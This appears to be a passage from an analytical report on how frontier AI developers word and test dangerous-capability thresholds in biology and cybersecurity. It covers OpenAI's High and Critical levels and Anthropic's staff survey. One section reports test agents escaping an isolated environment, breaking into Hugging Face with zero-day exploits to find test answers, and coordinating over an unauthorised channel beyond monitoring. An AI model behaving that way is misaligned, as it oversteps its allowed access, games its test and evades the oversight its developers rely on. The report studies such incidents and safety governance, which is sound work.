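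He complained that Google did not compare Gemini with humans. He could not tell whether Google believed that the model was weaker than an expert, that it was safe even if stronger, or both. A trial against experts could refute only the first belief. He objected that Anthropic mostly did not explain what its thresholds meant or which tests its decision depended on. He called two of the thresholds "absurd": the one in the planning trial and the requirement that a model beat experts on 27 of 33 questions. He also noticed that when Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it declared the laboratory question sets saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger, then used them again in the next card without mentioning this. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, but he argued that this did not show that Sonnet 4 was safe, because a weaker model can still be dangerous.

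He added that none of the three developers had said what results would change its conclusions. This needs qualifying for Anthropic, because its numerical thresholds imply which results would do so, although some thresholds were out of reach and the company did not strictly follow others.

Anthropic keeps some thresholds and results private because they are sensitive, but shares its full assessment with outside testers. It also admitted that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift" and relied on a probabilistic model to estimate this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that numerical limits on risk are hard to apply reliably because estimates of future harm are uncertain. Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy protects the public but doubt that it explains all the missing detail. The range of possible scores in a trial, for instance,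 would hardly help an attacker.

#### The cyber claims

OpenAI reported that o3 could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, cybersecurity exercises in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. o3 solved 59% of the challenges when given twelve attempts at each. Stein-Perlman cited the deep research model's higher score of 70% and objected that OpenAI never said what score would be dangerous.

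He described the 70% as a score without internet access. OpenAI reported it for the released model with web browsing, and reported 47% for the same model without browsing. The 70% overstates the model's skill, because the model had often found published solutions online. When OpenAI removed those cases, the success rate per single attempt fell from 29.6% to 17.7%. The objection still holds, because OpenAI wrote that even the most generous figure was below its High threshold but did not publish the threshold. Readers could infer only that it was above 70%.

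OpenAI's other reason was easier to test. o3 could not complete an attack on either of the two simulated networks OpenAI had built without being given part of the solution as code. A single unaided success would have counted against the claim. The security company Pattern Labs, which tested o3 separately, concluded that the model would give "only limited assistance to a moderately skilled cyberoffensive operator". This time "limited" came with a description of the user and a set of scores: 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones.

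A model reaches Google's critical level for cyber capability if it cuts the cost of a high-impact attack to a tenth or less, compared with the AI tools of 2024. On a new set of challenges, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of 8 easy, 11 of 28 medium and 4 of 12 hard ones. These scores reached Google's alert threshold, and the company warned that a revised model might reach the critical level within months. In May it repeated some of the tests on an updated version and found that the model had not reached that level. Stein-Perlman thought the scores were low enough to suggest that the model was safe, but he suspected that better tools would have raised them. Google did not explain how its test relates to the critical level, so nobody outside the company knows how many hard challenges correspond to a tenfold saving.

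Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold in its policy, but it named two groups of network challenges as its key indicators of catastrophic risk. Opus 4 solved two of the four challenges in one group. The other group consisted of three simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. Anthropic gave no score for Opus 4 on these and reported only "generally higher performance" than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which according to Stein-Perlman had already passed two of the three. It did not run Sonnet 4 on these networks, yet its conclusion that "the models do not demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities" covered both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

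### How elicitation moves a score

Stein-Perlman also charged that weak elicitation made the models look less capable than they were. Google's score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems from METR that take a person several hours. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 1 means the result matches a good human solution. The higher figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73 in Google's card) comes from METR's method, which counts the best of several attempts.

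METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* explains why the way of counting makes such a difference: most attempts by AI agents score close to 0, but a few do very well. Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt in ten scores 1 and the other nine score 0.05. The average is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145

If the model makes twelve attempts and keeps the best, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. The expected score is then

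0.72 × 1 + 0.28 × 0.05 = 0.73

A model's best score over several attempts is more informative than its average if the user can tell which attempt is best. An engineer who wants faster code can time twelve versions and keep the quickest, so the best score is the realistic one for much AI research. It may not be in biology. On a set of creative biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but scored 0.81 when Anthropic took the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic considered the average more faithful because an attacker would have no way to tell which answer was right. That is a good reason to prefer the average, but only for tasks where answers are hard to check.

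Google updated the number in its card but not the argument based on it. Google still puts the model at "roughly 10-30% of human expert performance" and infers from its poor median result that it could not speed up AI research much. This may be right, because a model can have a low median score and a high best score. But Google had not said in advance which RE-Bench score would change its conclusion, so a nearly fivefold rise in the score had no visible effect on that conclusion.

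Anthropic tested the model commonly called Claude 3.6 Sonnet on four RE-Bench problems and got a score of 0.21, whereas METR had earlier got 0.51. Anthropic got 0.24 for the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the two testers' scores for the same model differed by ten times as much as Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic attributed the difference from METR's result to its own internal infrastructure and called its scores "not directly comparable" with METR's.

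Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was worse. He had been more careful in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, writing that METR's way of reporting results seemed complicated and that he had not looked into it. Some of the gap between 0.21 and 0.51 may well come from how attempts were counted. In *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025), for example, METR used a set-up that keeps the best of several attempts. If METR did the same here, both scores could be correct measurements of different things. Either way, Anthropic's description of its result as "well below human performance" is a much weaker claim if a different procedure more than doubles the score.

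### From "not yet" to "cannot rule out"

Within about three months of Opus 4's release, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had also said that their strongest models might have dangerous biology abilities. OpenAI did so in July in *ChatGPT agent*, the system card for a model that can operate a web browser and run code. It said it would treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry and activate the matching safeguards, although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice. On 1 August, Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) for what was then its strongest model.

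Whether this was a surprise depends on whose statements one had read. OpenAI had predicted in February and again in April that a model would cross the threshold in the near future, so anyone who took that at face value should not have been surprised in July. But the prediction gave no date or probability, and a crossing in May 2025 or mid-2026 would also have fitted it.

Google's text comes closer to a real forecast, but it needed a percentage and a date to be testable. In May, Google expressed confidence that models developed before its next regular tests were "unlikely" to reach the critical level in biology. If "unlikely" meant a 10% chance, reaching that level would have carried 3.3 bits of surprise, and if it meant 30%, only 1.7. The card doesn't give the interval between tests, so readers could not tell whether it covered a model released in August.

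It is not clear, though, that the forecast event occurred, because the developers had said only that their models might have the ability. OpenAI's statements in April and July could describe identical test results, because a model "on the cusp" of helping novices has not definitively been shown to help them. In April OpenAI did not classify o3 as High because it lacked proof, but in July it put ChatGPT agent in that category without such proof. Part of the change may therefore be in the standard of proof rather than in the models.

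The later decisions also concerned newer models, so they don't show that any of the three spring verdicts was wrong. Checking a verdict would have meant running a trial on o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Sonnet 4 and comparing the result with a limit the developer had published. Only Anthropic had published a limit for such a trial.

Precautionary wording lets developers add safeguards before anyone has proved the danger. Anthropic kept its safeguards for the next version, Opus 4.1, again "as a precautionary measure", according to its *Claude 4.1 System Card*. But such wording gives the public less to check. A 2026 post, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, proposes smaller steps below the main threshold, each tied to something a developer can measure, such as how long trial participants take to finish or how often an expert has to correct the model. Developers could then tighten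 safeguards without anyone having to settle whether the model had "definitively" crossed the main threshold.

### Claude Opus 4.5 and the wording in 2026

Once developers assumed that a model could help novices, the argument moved to the next threshold. At Anthropic this was ASL-4, substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. In May 2025 Anthropic had described its models as "significantly far away" from it. In November it released Claude Opus 4.5. To argue that this model was still below the threshold it relied mostly on a text-based uplift trial, and the result came very close to the limit. (For the model's ability to do AI research, it leaned on a staff survey.)

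The phrase "significantly far away" had no unit, so the change to very close six months later may have reflected fast progress over a large distance, or a distance that was modest all along. The evidence had also changed. In May Anthropic had used biology questions, six computational tasks and two days of probing by one expert, and it had warned that its work on this threshold was preliminary. On two of the six tasks, many of the models' answers were already above the lower limit, which Anthropic attributed partly to answers the models could look up or remember.

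A result just under a limit is also weak evidence that the model is below it, unless the margin of error is smaller than the remaining gap. If scores in the Opus 4.5 trial varied as much as in the Opus 4 trial, a model slightly over the limit could easily have produced the same result. Anthropic's verdict may still have been correct, but the trial alone could not establish it, so Anthropic also had to rely on expert judgement.

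Google's later *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes critical levels as those at which a model without safeguards may pose "heightened risk of severe harm", whereas the Gemini 2.5 Pro card used "significant risk". Both "heightened" and "significant" are matters of degree, and "heightened" also needs a baseline. OpenAI extended its precautionary approach to cybersecurity in 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex.

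Anthropic has replaced its biology levels with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and the higher CB-2. On its transparency pages, Anthropic reports that it released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections as Claude Opus 5, "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities". No test of the model could show this statement to be false, because it describes a policy. The wording is also more candid than "below the thresholds of concern", because it doesn't imply that the decision was based on a conclusive measurement.

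The claims that a later finding could contradict now concern CB-2. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model would have to perform like a world-leading expert or a top research team to cross this threshold. Most of the reasons for placing Mythos Preview below it are qualitative, such as that it over-engineers its plans and is bad at telling workable approaches from unworkable ones. One reason is a count from a trial, in which no participant produced a plan that expert graders judged both highly uplifted by the model and credible to carry out. A single such plan would have been evidence against the claim that the model is below CB-2.

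*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 is probably below CB-2. But the reviewers found that Anthropic's case rested largely on subjective evidence and that the company had become less confident in it. They want a third party to see all the unpublished data, ask Anthropic follow-up questions and publish its own conclusions. They expect that more powerful models will need a deeper evaluation than this one.

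## OpenAI's cybersecurity risk levels in 2026

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity and added safeguards, but wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached that level. It had used the same wording for biology the previous July. Five months after the release, other OpenAI models broke into another company's systems during a test. Even with a real attack to compare with OpenAI's definitions, people still disagreed about which level the models had reached.

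### How OpenAI defines High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes two ways a model can reach each level. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A hardened target is one that its owner has taken extra steps to protect.

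A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find zero-day flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits "of all severity levels" for them. A zero-day is a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and an exploit uses a flaw to break in. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out "novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

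When a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must secure it against theft, guard against misuse before releasing it outside the company, and guard against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) before using it on a large scale inside the company. At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI has called High and Critical "two clear thresholds". Some of the words in them are clear.

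| Wording | What a test can settle | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| High: "end-to-end" attacks | Whether a person had to step in | How often the model must succeed |
| High: "reasonably hardened" | Which defences the target had | How many defences are reasonable |
| High: "operationally relevant" | Whether an exploit works | Which flaws matter to real attackers |
| High: "removes existing bottlenecks" | Very little | Which bottlenecks, and as of what year |
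| Critical: "functional zero-day exploits" | Whether the exploit works and the flaw was unknown | Very little |
| Critical: "of all severity levels" | How severe each flaw is | Whether one very severe flaw is enough |
| Critical: "many" critical systems | How many systems the model broke | How many are "many", and which are critical |
| Critical: "novel strategies" | Whether anyone has recorded the same attack before | How different an attack must be |
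| Critical: "only a high level desired goal" | What instructions the model had | Very little |

OpenAI also described High differently in a post covered on 10 December by Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI wrote that High models could develop zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. The first criterion resembles the framework's definition of Critical more than its definition of High. The second is easier to meet than the framework's definition of High, because a model can assist an intruder without automating anything. A model that made expert hackers much faster could therefore be High under the December post but not under the framework.

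### GPT-5.3-Codex and "definitive evidence"

Scores on a capture-the-flag test rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. By December, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach its High level of cybersecurity capability. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it released with the cybersecurity safeguards for that level.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains how the company decided the model's cybersecurity risk level. OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or stay hidden. It used one test for each skill and set a threshold for passing it. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests.

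GPT-5.3-Codex matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on capture-the-flag challenges. On CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications, it scored 90%, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. It improved most on OpenAI's simulated networks, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8. OpenAI counted a scenario as complete if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded.

OpenAI did not give the thresholds in the card. It wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex had lacked the consistency required for High, and it measures consistency with CVE-Bench. If it based that judgement on the CVE-Bench scores, the cut-off was between 87% and 90%. OpenAI ran each of the 34 challenges three times, so the two models' scores differed by about three attempts out of 102.

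OpenAI also wrote that excelling on all three tests is "necessary but not sufficient" for High. A low score could therefore show that a model was below High, but as long as OpenAI relied on these tests, it could not have definitive evidence that a model had reached High, however capable the model was.

The tests mainly lacked a hardened target. OpenAI acknowledged that its simulated networks did not represent one, because they mostly lacked the defences and monitoring that might stop an intruder. GPT-5.3-Codex failed the scenario in which automated defences could lock it out. In separate tests by the security company Irregular, the model solved none of the challenges in a set of multi-stage attacks. However, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used the model to find new bugs in real software. Irregular's result suggests that the model fell short on the first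 route to High, while CAISI's suggests that it may have been close on the second. OpenAI reported both results but did not explain how it weighed them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less guarded, saying that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to hit High for cybersecurity (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). This is a claim about what the model can do, so if testers had it attack defended networks and look for important flaws, and it failed at both, they would have good grounds for saying that Altman was wrong.

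The card commits OpenAI to much less than Altman's statement does. As with Anthropic's handling of Opus 4, "treating" the model as High is a decision about safeguards, and "definitive evidence" refers only to what OpenAI knew in February. The difference also affects OpenAI's duties, because its framework sets requirements for models that "reach" or "cross" a threshold. Altman's statement puts GPT-5.3-Codex under those requirements. The card's wording would let OpenAI argue that it adopted the safeguards voluntarily, although it does not seem to have used that argument in the dispute that followed.

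### The dispute over misalignment safeguards

Outsiders can at least check whether OpenAI is treating a model as High by looking for the safeguards. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, checked within days of the release and concluded that the misalignment safeguards were missing. Since January, California's SB 53 had required large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the group accused OpenAI of breaking the law as well as its own policy. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

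The disagreement is about a table in the framework. In the column of safeguards for High cyber models, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and attaches no further condition. In the risk column beside it, OpenAI explains that a model able to get past its monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to act alone over long periods).

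The Midas Project took the safeguards column literally. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, thought that OpenAI was calling the criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had not followed its plan. He wrote that he had read the documents and "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account, that two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, came to the same view. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the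 law requires so little. A company can adopt almost any plan and change it when needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. The group added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

The wording can be read either way, but the critics' reading is better. OpenAI's reading has some support, because the risk column gives the reason for the safeguard, and it is sensible not to require a safeguard where that reason is absent. But in another table in the framework, OpenAI lists arguments that could show its protections against a misaligned model to be sufficient, and the first is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. Under that table, a lack of autonomy is a way of meeting the requirement rather than an exemption from it. OpenAI would have to document the lack of autonomy, and its Safety Advisory Group would have to assess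 it. OpenAI also conceded in the card that its monitoring of internal use was not yet adequate for such a document.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the outcome depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" this ability on proxy evaluations, which test something related, and that internal experts had confirmed the judgement. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not prove the ability was absent, particularly when an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

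The card also contains evidence against OpenAI's verdict. OpenAI wrote that the results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy" and reported that CAISI had seen the model make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours. These findings don't contradict the verdict, because a model can improve and still fall short. But without a threshold, nobody outside OpenAI could tell how far short it fell.

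OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough to cause a High-level harm, "e.g., a cyberattack", without human direction and with "successful social engineering attacks when needed". This is almost the same as the first route to High, which is automating an attack from start to finish. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. It is hard to see how OpenAI could then be confident that the model lacked long-range autonomy, unless the model was bad at social engineering, and OpenAI did not give that as its reason.

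OpenAI also treated the two uncertainties in opposite ways. Because it could not show that the model was below High, it assumed that the model might be High and added safeguards. It could not measure long-range autonomy well either, but it assumed that the model lacked this ability and left safeguards out. Both statements accurately described its evidence. OpenAI's decisions depended on which side had the burden of proof, which the framework doesn't specify for autonomy.

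### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with their usual refusals reduced. Agents (copies of a model that work on a task with tools) escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July and called the incident "unprecedented".

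According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents acting without human direction used several previously unknown flaws, gained full control of a Hugging Face server and obtained some private data. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part.

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at the company's offices on behalf of METR. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI had not authorised.

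Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that several experts thought the models had met the Critical definition. Calvin said it looked "awfully like" the internal model had met it, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Johnston thought a plain reading "would say yes", because the model had worked independently over a weekend, trying different lines of attack and combining several zero-days. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold works.

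Johnston also acknowledged that OpenAI could disagree, because the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether those used against Hugging Face qualified. A model might also have to find a flaw that gives control over the core of an operating system.

The incident does not show that the agents reached Critical by the first route. They met the testable parts of the definition by successfully exploiting new flaws without human help. But they broke into only a few systems, which is not obviously "many", and a site for sharing AI models may not be a "critical" system in the way a power grid is.

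The case for the second route is much stronger. The agents carried out a complete attack with very little instruction. OpenAI had asked them only to solve test problems, so they chose the target themselves. As for "novel strategies", OpenAI's framework lists operations that use new zero-days as an example of novel operations, and after the incident OpenAI wrote that advanced models can "discover and exploit novel attack paths in real-world systems".

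It remains unclear whether Hugging Face's systems were "hardened", because OpenAI sets no standard for that word. It is also unclear whether the definition, which refers to what a "model" can do, covers this case, in which hundreds of agents pooled their work. OpenAI thought this amplified their abilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone". The second doubt is weaker, because an attacker with access to the model could also run hundreds of copies.

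OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models were Critical. A spokesperson said the company was conducting a thorough review and would publish what it learned. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI added that it would take the matter to its Safety Advisory Group under the framework after the review. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High and not Critical. Its 26 August summary of findings gives no level for the research model, which had done most of the damage.

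OpenAI acted much as the Critical level would have required. It shut down the research model and restricted access to it, paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. The public could not tell from these steps whether OpenAI thought the research model had reached Critical.

The incident also revived the February dispute. Johnston argued that whatever was true of GPT-5.3-Codex, the model that attacked Hugging Face "clearly has long-range autonomy", and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring of models' written reasoning had not covered these tests, and estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring misalignment safeguards for a High model with long-range autonomy. The remaining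 question is whether a series of tests counts as "large-scale internal deployment".

### Astra moves from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

In the same announcement of 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model, and that Astra "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face". The second statement is narrow, since it covers only Astra and the Hugging Face breach. It is compatible with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which reports that another internal model from Astra's family had obtained administrator access during a separate run inside OpenAI's own systems.

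On 1 September OpenAI stopped hedging and said it now believed that Astra "meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold" (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Experts had tested the model against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in each and combined them into a working attack, and the attack on the operating system gave it full control of the machine. Astra also discovered and used two zero-days during a benchmark of 20 recently disclosed flaws. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after concluding that its safeguards were sufficient.

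This evidence partly shows what OpenAI means by its definition. Control of an operating system is roughly as severe as Johnston had thought the definition might require. The expert tests OpenAI described covered two kinds of product, so either "many" means a small number or OpenAI extrapolated. OpenAI's plain-language summary of the definition mentions "many well-protected systems" but leaves out "of all severity levels" and "critical", the two phrases that had made it hardest to say whether the July models qualified.

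OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the need for internal safeguards to the model's cyber capabilities "and ability to act autonomously". This matches the company's February interpretation of its framework. At the Critical level, however, the framework requires safeguards during development whether or not a model is autonomous.

OpenAI's wording about whether a model had reached a risk threshold changed from "cannot rule out" to "meets" in 25 days. Developers can therefore get definitive evidence, at least for a model well above the threshold, by having experts use it to attack real, defended products. The framework provides for such "deep dives" when automated tests are inconclusive. GPT-5.3-Codex may have been a borderline model, which is harder to classify. In September, OpenAI still described it as the first model it had "treated as" High.

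On 25 August, a week before OpenAI's verdict, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) dropped the company's hedging in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, writing that OpenAI had said Astra "hit a critical safety threshold". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) used "may have reached", which is closer to the company's wording.

The framework also contains a forecast that now looks wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level. Axios reported on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI was still rewriting the document, but OpenAI had already been unable to rule out Critical for Astra. OpenAI attached no probability to "we expect", so readers can tell that the forecast missed but not by how much.

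### Whether later events contradicted the February text

The break-in and Astra's results involved other models, so they don't contradict what OpenAI wrote about GPT-5.3-Codex. The research model and GPT-5.6 Sol came months later, and Astra was even stronger. At most, the events show that by July OpenAI's models could do serious damage on their own. That makes it somewhat more plausible that the February model was also more capable than its tests suggested, but a trial of that model would be much better evidence.

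Even such a trial could not have contradicted the February text. Both "cannot rule out" and no "definitive evidence" would have been consistent with GPT-5.3-Codex breaking into every defended network that testers gave it, or into none. The same is true of the statement about autonomy, because a model can have an ability that it fails to "demonstrate" on proxy tests.

Readers would also have disagreed about how surprising a success was. A reader who took "cannot rule out" to mean a 20% chance of High would have been surprised by 2.3 bits, while one who took it to mean 70%, because the model had passed every threshold, would have been surprised by only 0.5 bits.

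OpenAI could have written something like this: "We think there is a 60% chance that GPT-5.3-Codex is High. We will count it as High if, with its safeguards off and no human help, it takes over at least three of ten defended test networks, with 16 attempts at each. An outside tester will publish the result by 1 May." The figures are invented, but the test resembles those OpenAI was already running, with defences added. Either result would have settled whether the model was High by that standard. With a 60% forecast, neither would have been very surprising (1.3 bits at most), so OpenAI would have risked little embarrassment. This test covers only the first route to High, and OpenAI would have needed a similar one for finding flaws.

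OpenAI needed to name its proxy test for autonomy and the score at which it would consider the ability present. The Midas Project could then have checked whether the earlier model, which it said already led such benchmarks, had reached that score. OpenAI could have avoided the safeguards dispute without any measurement by adding the words "if the model also has long-range autonomy" to the right column before the release.

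To be testable, the definition of Critical would need a number in place of "many", a list of the kinds of flaw that "all severity levels" covers, and examples of systems that count as hardened. It should also state whether a group of agents counts as one model. If naming the target systems would help attackers, OpenAI could give the list to an outside body before testing begins. In the February card, OpenAI promised "additional clarity, specificity" on internal deployment in future versions of the framework. The July dispute showed that the definition of Critical also needs to be clearer and more specific.

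## Anthropic's staff survey and the claim of "very low" risk

OpenAI's trouble with High and Critical came largely from undefined words such as "many" and "hardened". Anthropic's threshold for AI that does research is more concrete. A model reaches it when it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", but it was hard to determine whether a model could do that. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was "very low". Its main evidence was a survey of 16 of its own staff.

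The report gave four verdicts on risk, none of them as a number. Anthropic called the risks from sabotage by its models and from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new kinds of weapon low "but with substantial uncertainty". The verdict on automated research was the most reassuring and the only one without a qualification.

### How the argument came to depend on a survey

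Anthropic worries that models able to do most research work could speed up a field enough to upset the balance of power within or between countries. If such models also had dangerous goals, they might use the new technology to take control from humanity altogether. Anthropic thought the stakes could be several times higher than for any other danger in the report.

Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not yet perform as well as an entry-level researcher and so was far from automating all of the company's AI research. Anthropic treated AI research as an "early proxy" for other fields, so it inferred that the model could not automate those either, and that a catastrophe was very unlikely.

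Anthropic had relied on tests to support the first of these claims, but Opus 4.6 saturated most of them. On one set of tasks, modelled on the company's own research projects, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the abilities of an entry-level researcher, and the model scored 0.61. Another test required it to make code run faster. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work) and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental version. It still missed a few targets, such as writing a compiler that passed 90% of the harder checks.

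Anthropic acknowledged this in the model's system card, published the same month. It wrote that most of its automated tests no longer helped to rule out the threshold, that its decision rested "primarily" on the staff survey, and that the case was "more tenuous than for any previous model". It placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone" where "the margin to the threshold is unclear". In the risk report, Anthropic again said that its position was getting harder to demonstrate, but the wording of its verdict did not reflect this doubt.

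### What "unlikely" left open

Anthropic asked staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. METR saw the survey questions while preparing its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at one in a million.

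Agreement among the 16 does not narrow this range. If 16 people each think there is a 40% chance of rain, their agreement doesn't make rain unlikely. The staff were judging the same model with much the same information, so their answers were not independent evidence. Anthropic would have received the same survey results whether all 16 had put the chance that the model could do the job at 40% or at 1%. A later discovery that it could do the job would have carried 1.3 bits of surprise in the first case and 6.6 bits in the second.

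The range from 0% to 50% is the chance that the model has the ability. The risk of a catastrophe could be much lower, because it equals that chance multiplied by the chance of a catastrophe if the model does have the ability. Even if the first figure were 50%, the risk would be below one in 1,000 as long as the second was below one in 500. That is quite possible, because a model that can replace junior staff is still some way from running a whole research programme. But Anthropic gave no estimate of the second figure. It wrote that it had no consensus on how likely the harm was, and it attributed its verdict to "the capability limitations noted above", although the survey had not settled whether the model had those limitations.

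The three-month deadline does little to make the answers checkable. Staff were judging what the model could be made into, so the deadline could pass without testing their answers unless somebody tried to build the necessary scaffolding. Even a serious attempt that failed would have been consistent with every estimate below 50%.

### Five other answers, and one that was missing

At first, 11 of the 16 staff chose "unlikely", three thought the replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five who had not chosen "unlikely". It had some reason to, because several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to the system card, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic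 on reflection.

In the risk report, Anthropic wrote that none of the participants "believed" the model met the threshold, and did not mention the first answers. METR learned from correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly said the threshold was not met. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR replied that this made the summary inaccurate, and that Anthropic should have reported one missing answer and 15 answers of "under 50%" after follow-up.

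Even for those 15, "none believed" sounds stronger than it is. It would be true of someone who saw a 45% chance that the model meets the threshold, but most readers would probably take it to mean that the staff were somewhat confident the model fell short.

METR also thought the follow-up could have biased the result, since people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a questionnaire. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up would not have caught it if one of the 11 had misread the question in a way that made the risk look lower.

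### Framing, size and calibration

The questionnaire was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" (ASL-4 was Anthropic's name for the safety level linked to this threshold). Anthropic told staff at the start that their answers were a main input to "ruling out or in ASL-4". The key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this wording might lead staff to understate what the model could do, but rated this a minor issue. It did not object to stating the survey's purpose.

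METR also considered the small sample a minor issue. Five of the 16 people surveyed (31%) first answered that the model could do the job soon or already. If the 16 had been a random sample of technical staff, the 95% interval would run from about 11% to 59%, so a majority of staff could have thought the same. After the follow-up, none of the 15 who answered said so, but on the same assumption, up to about 18% of all technical staff could still have thought it.

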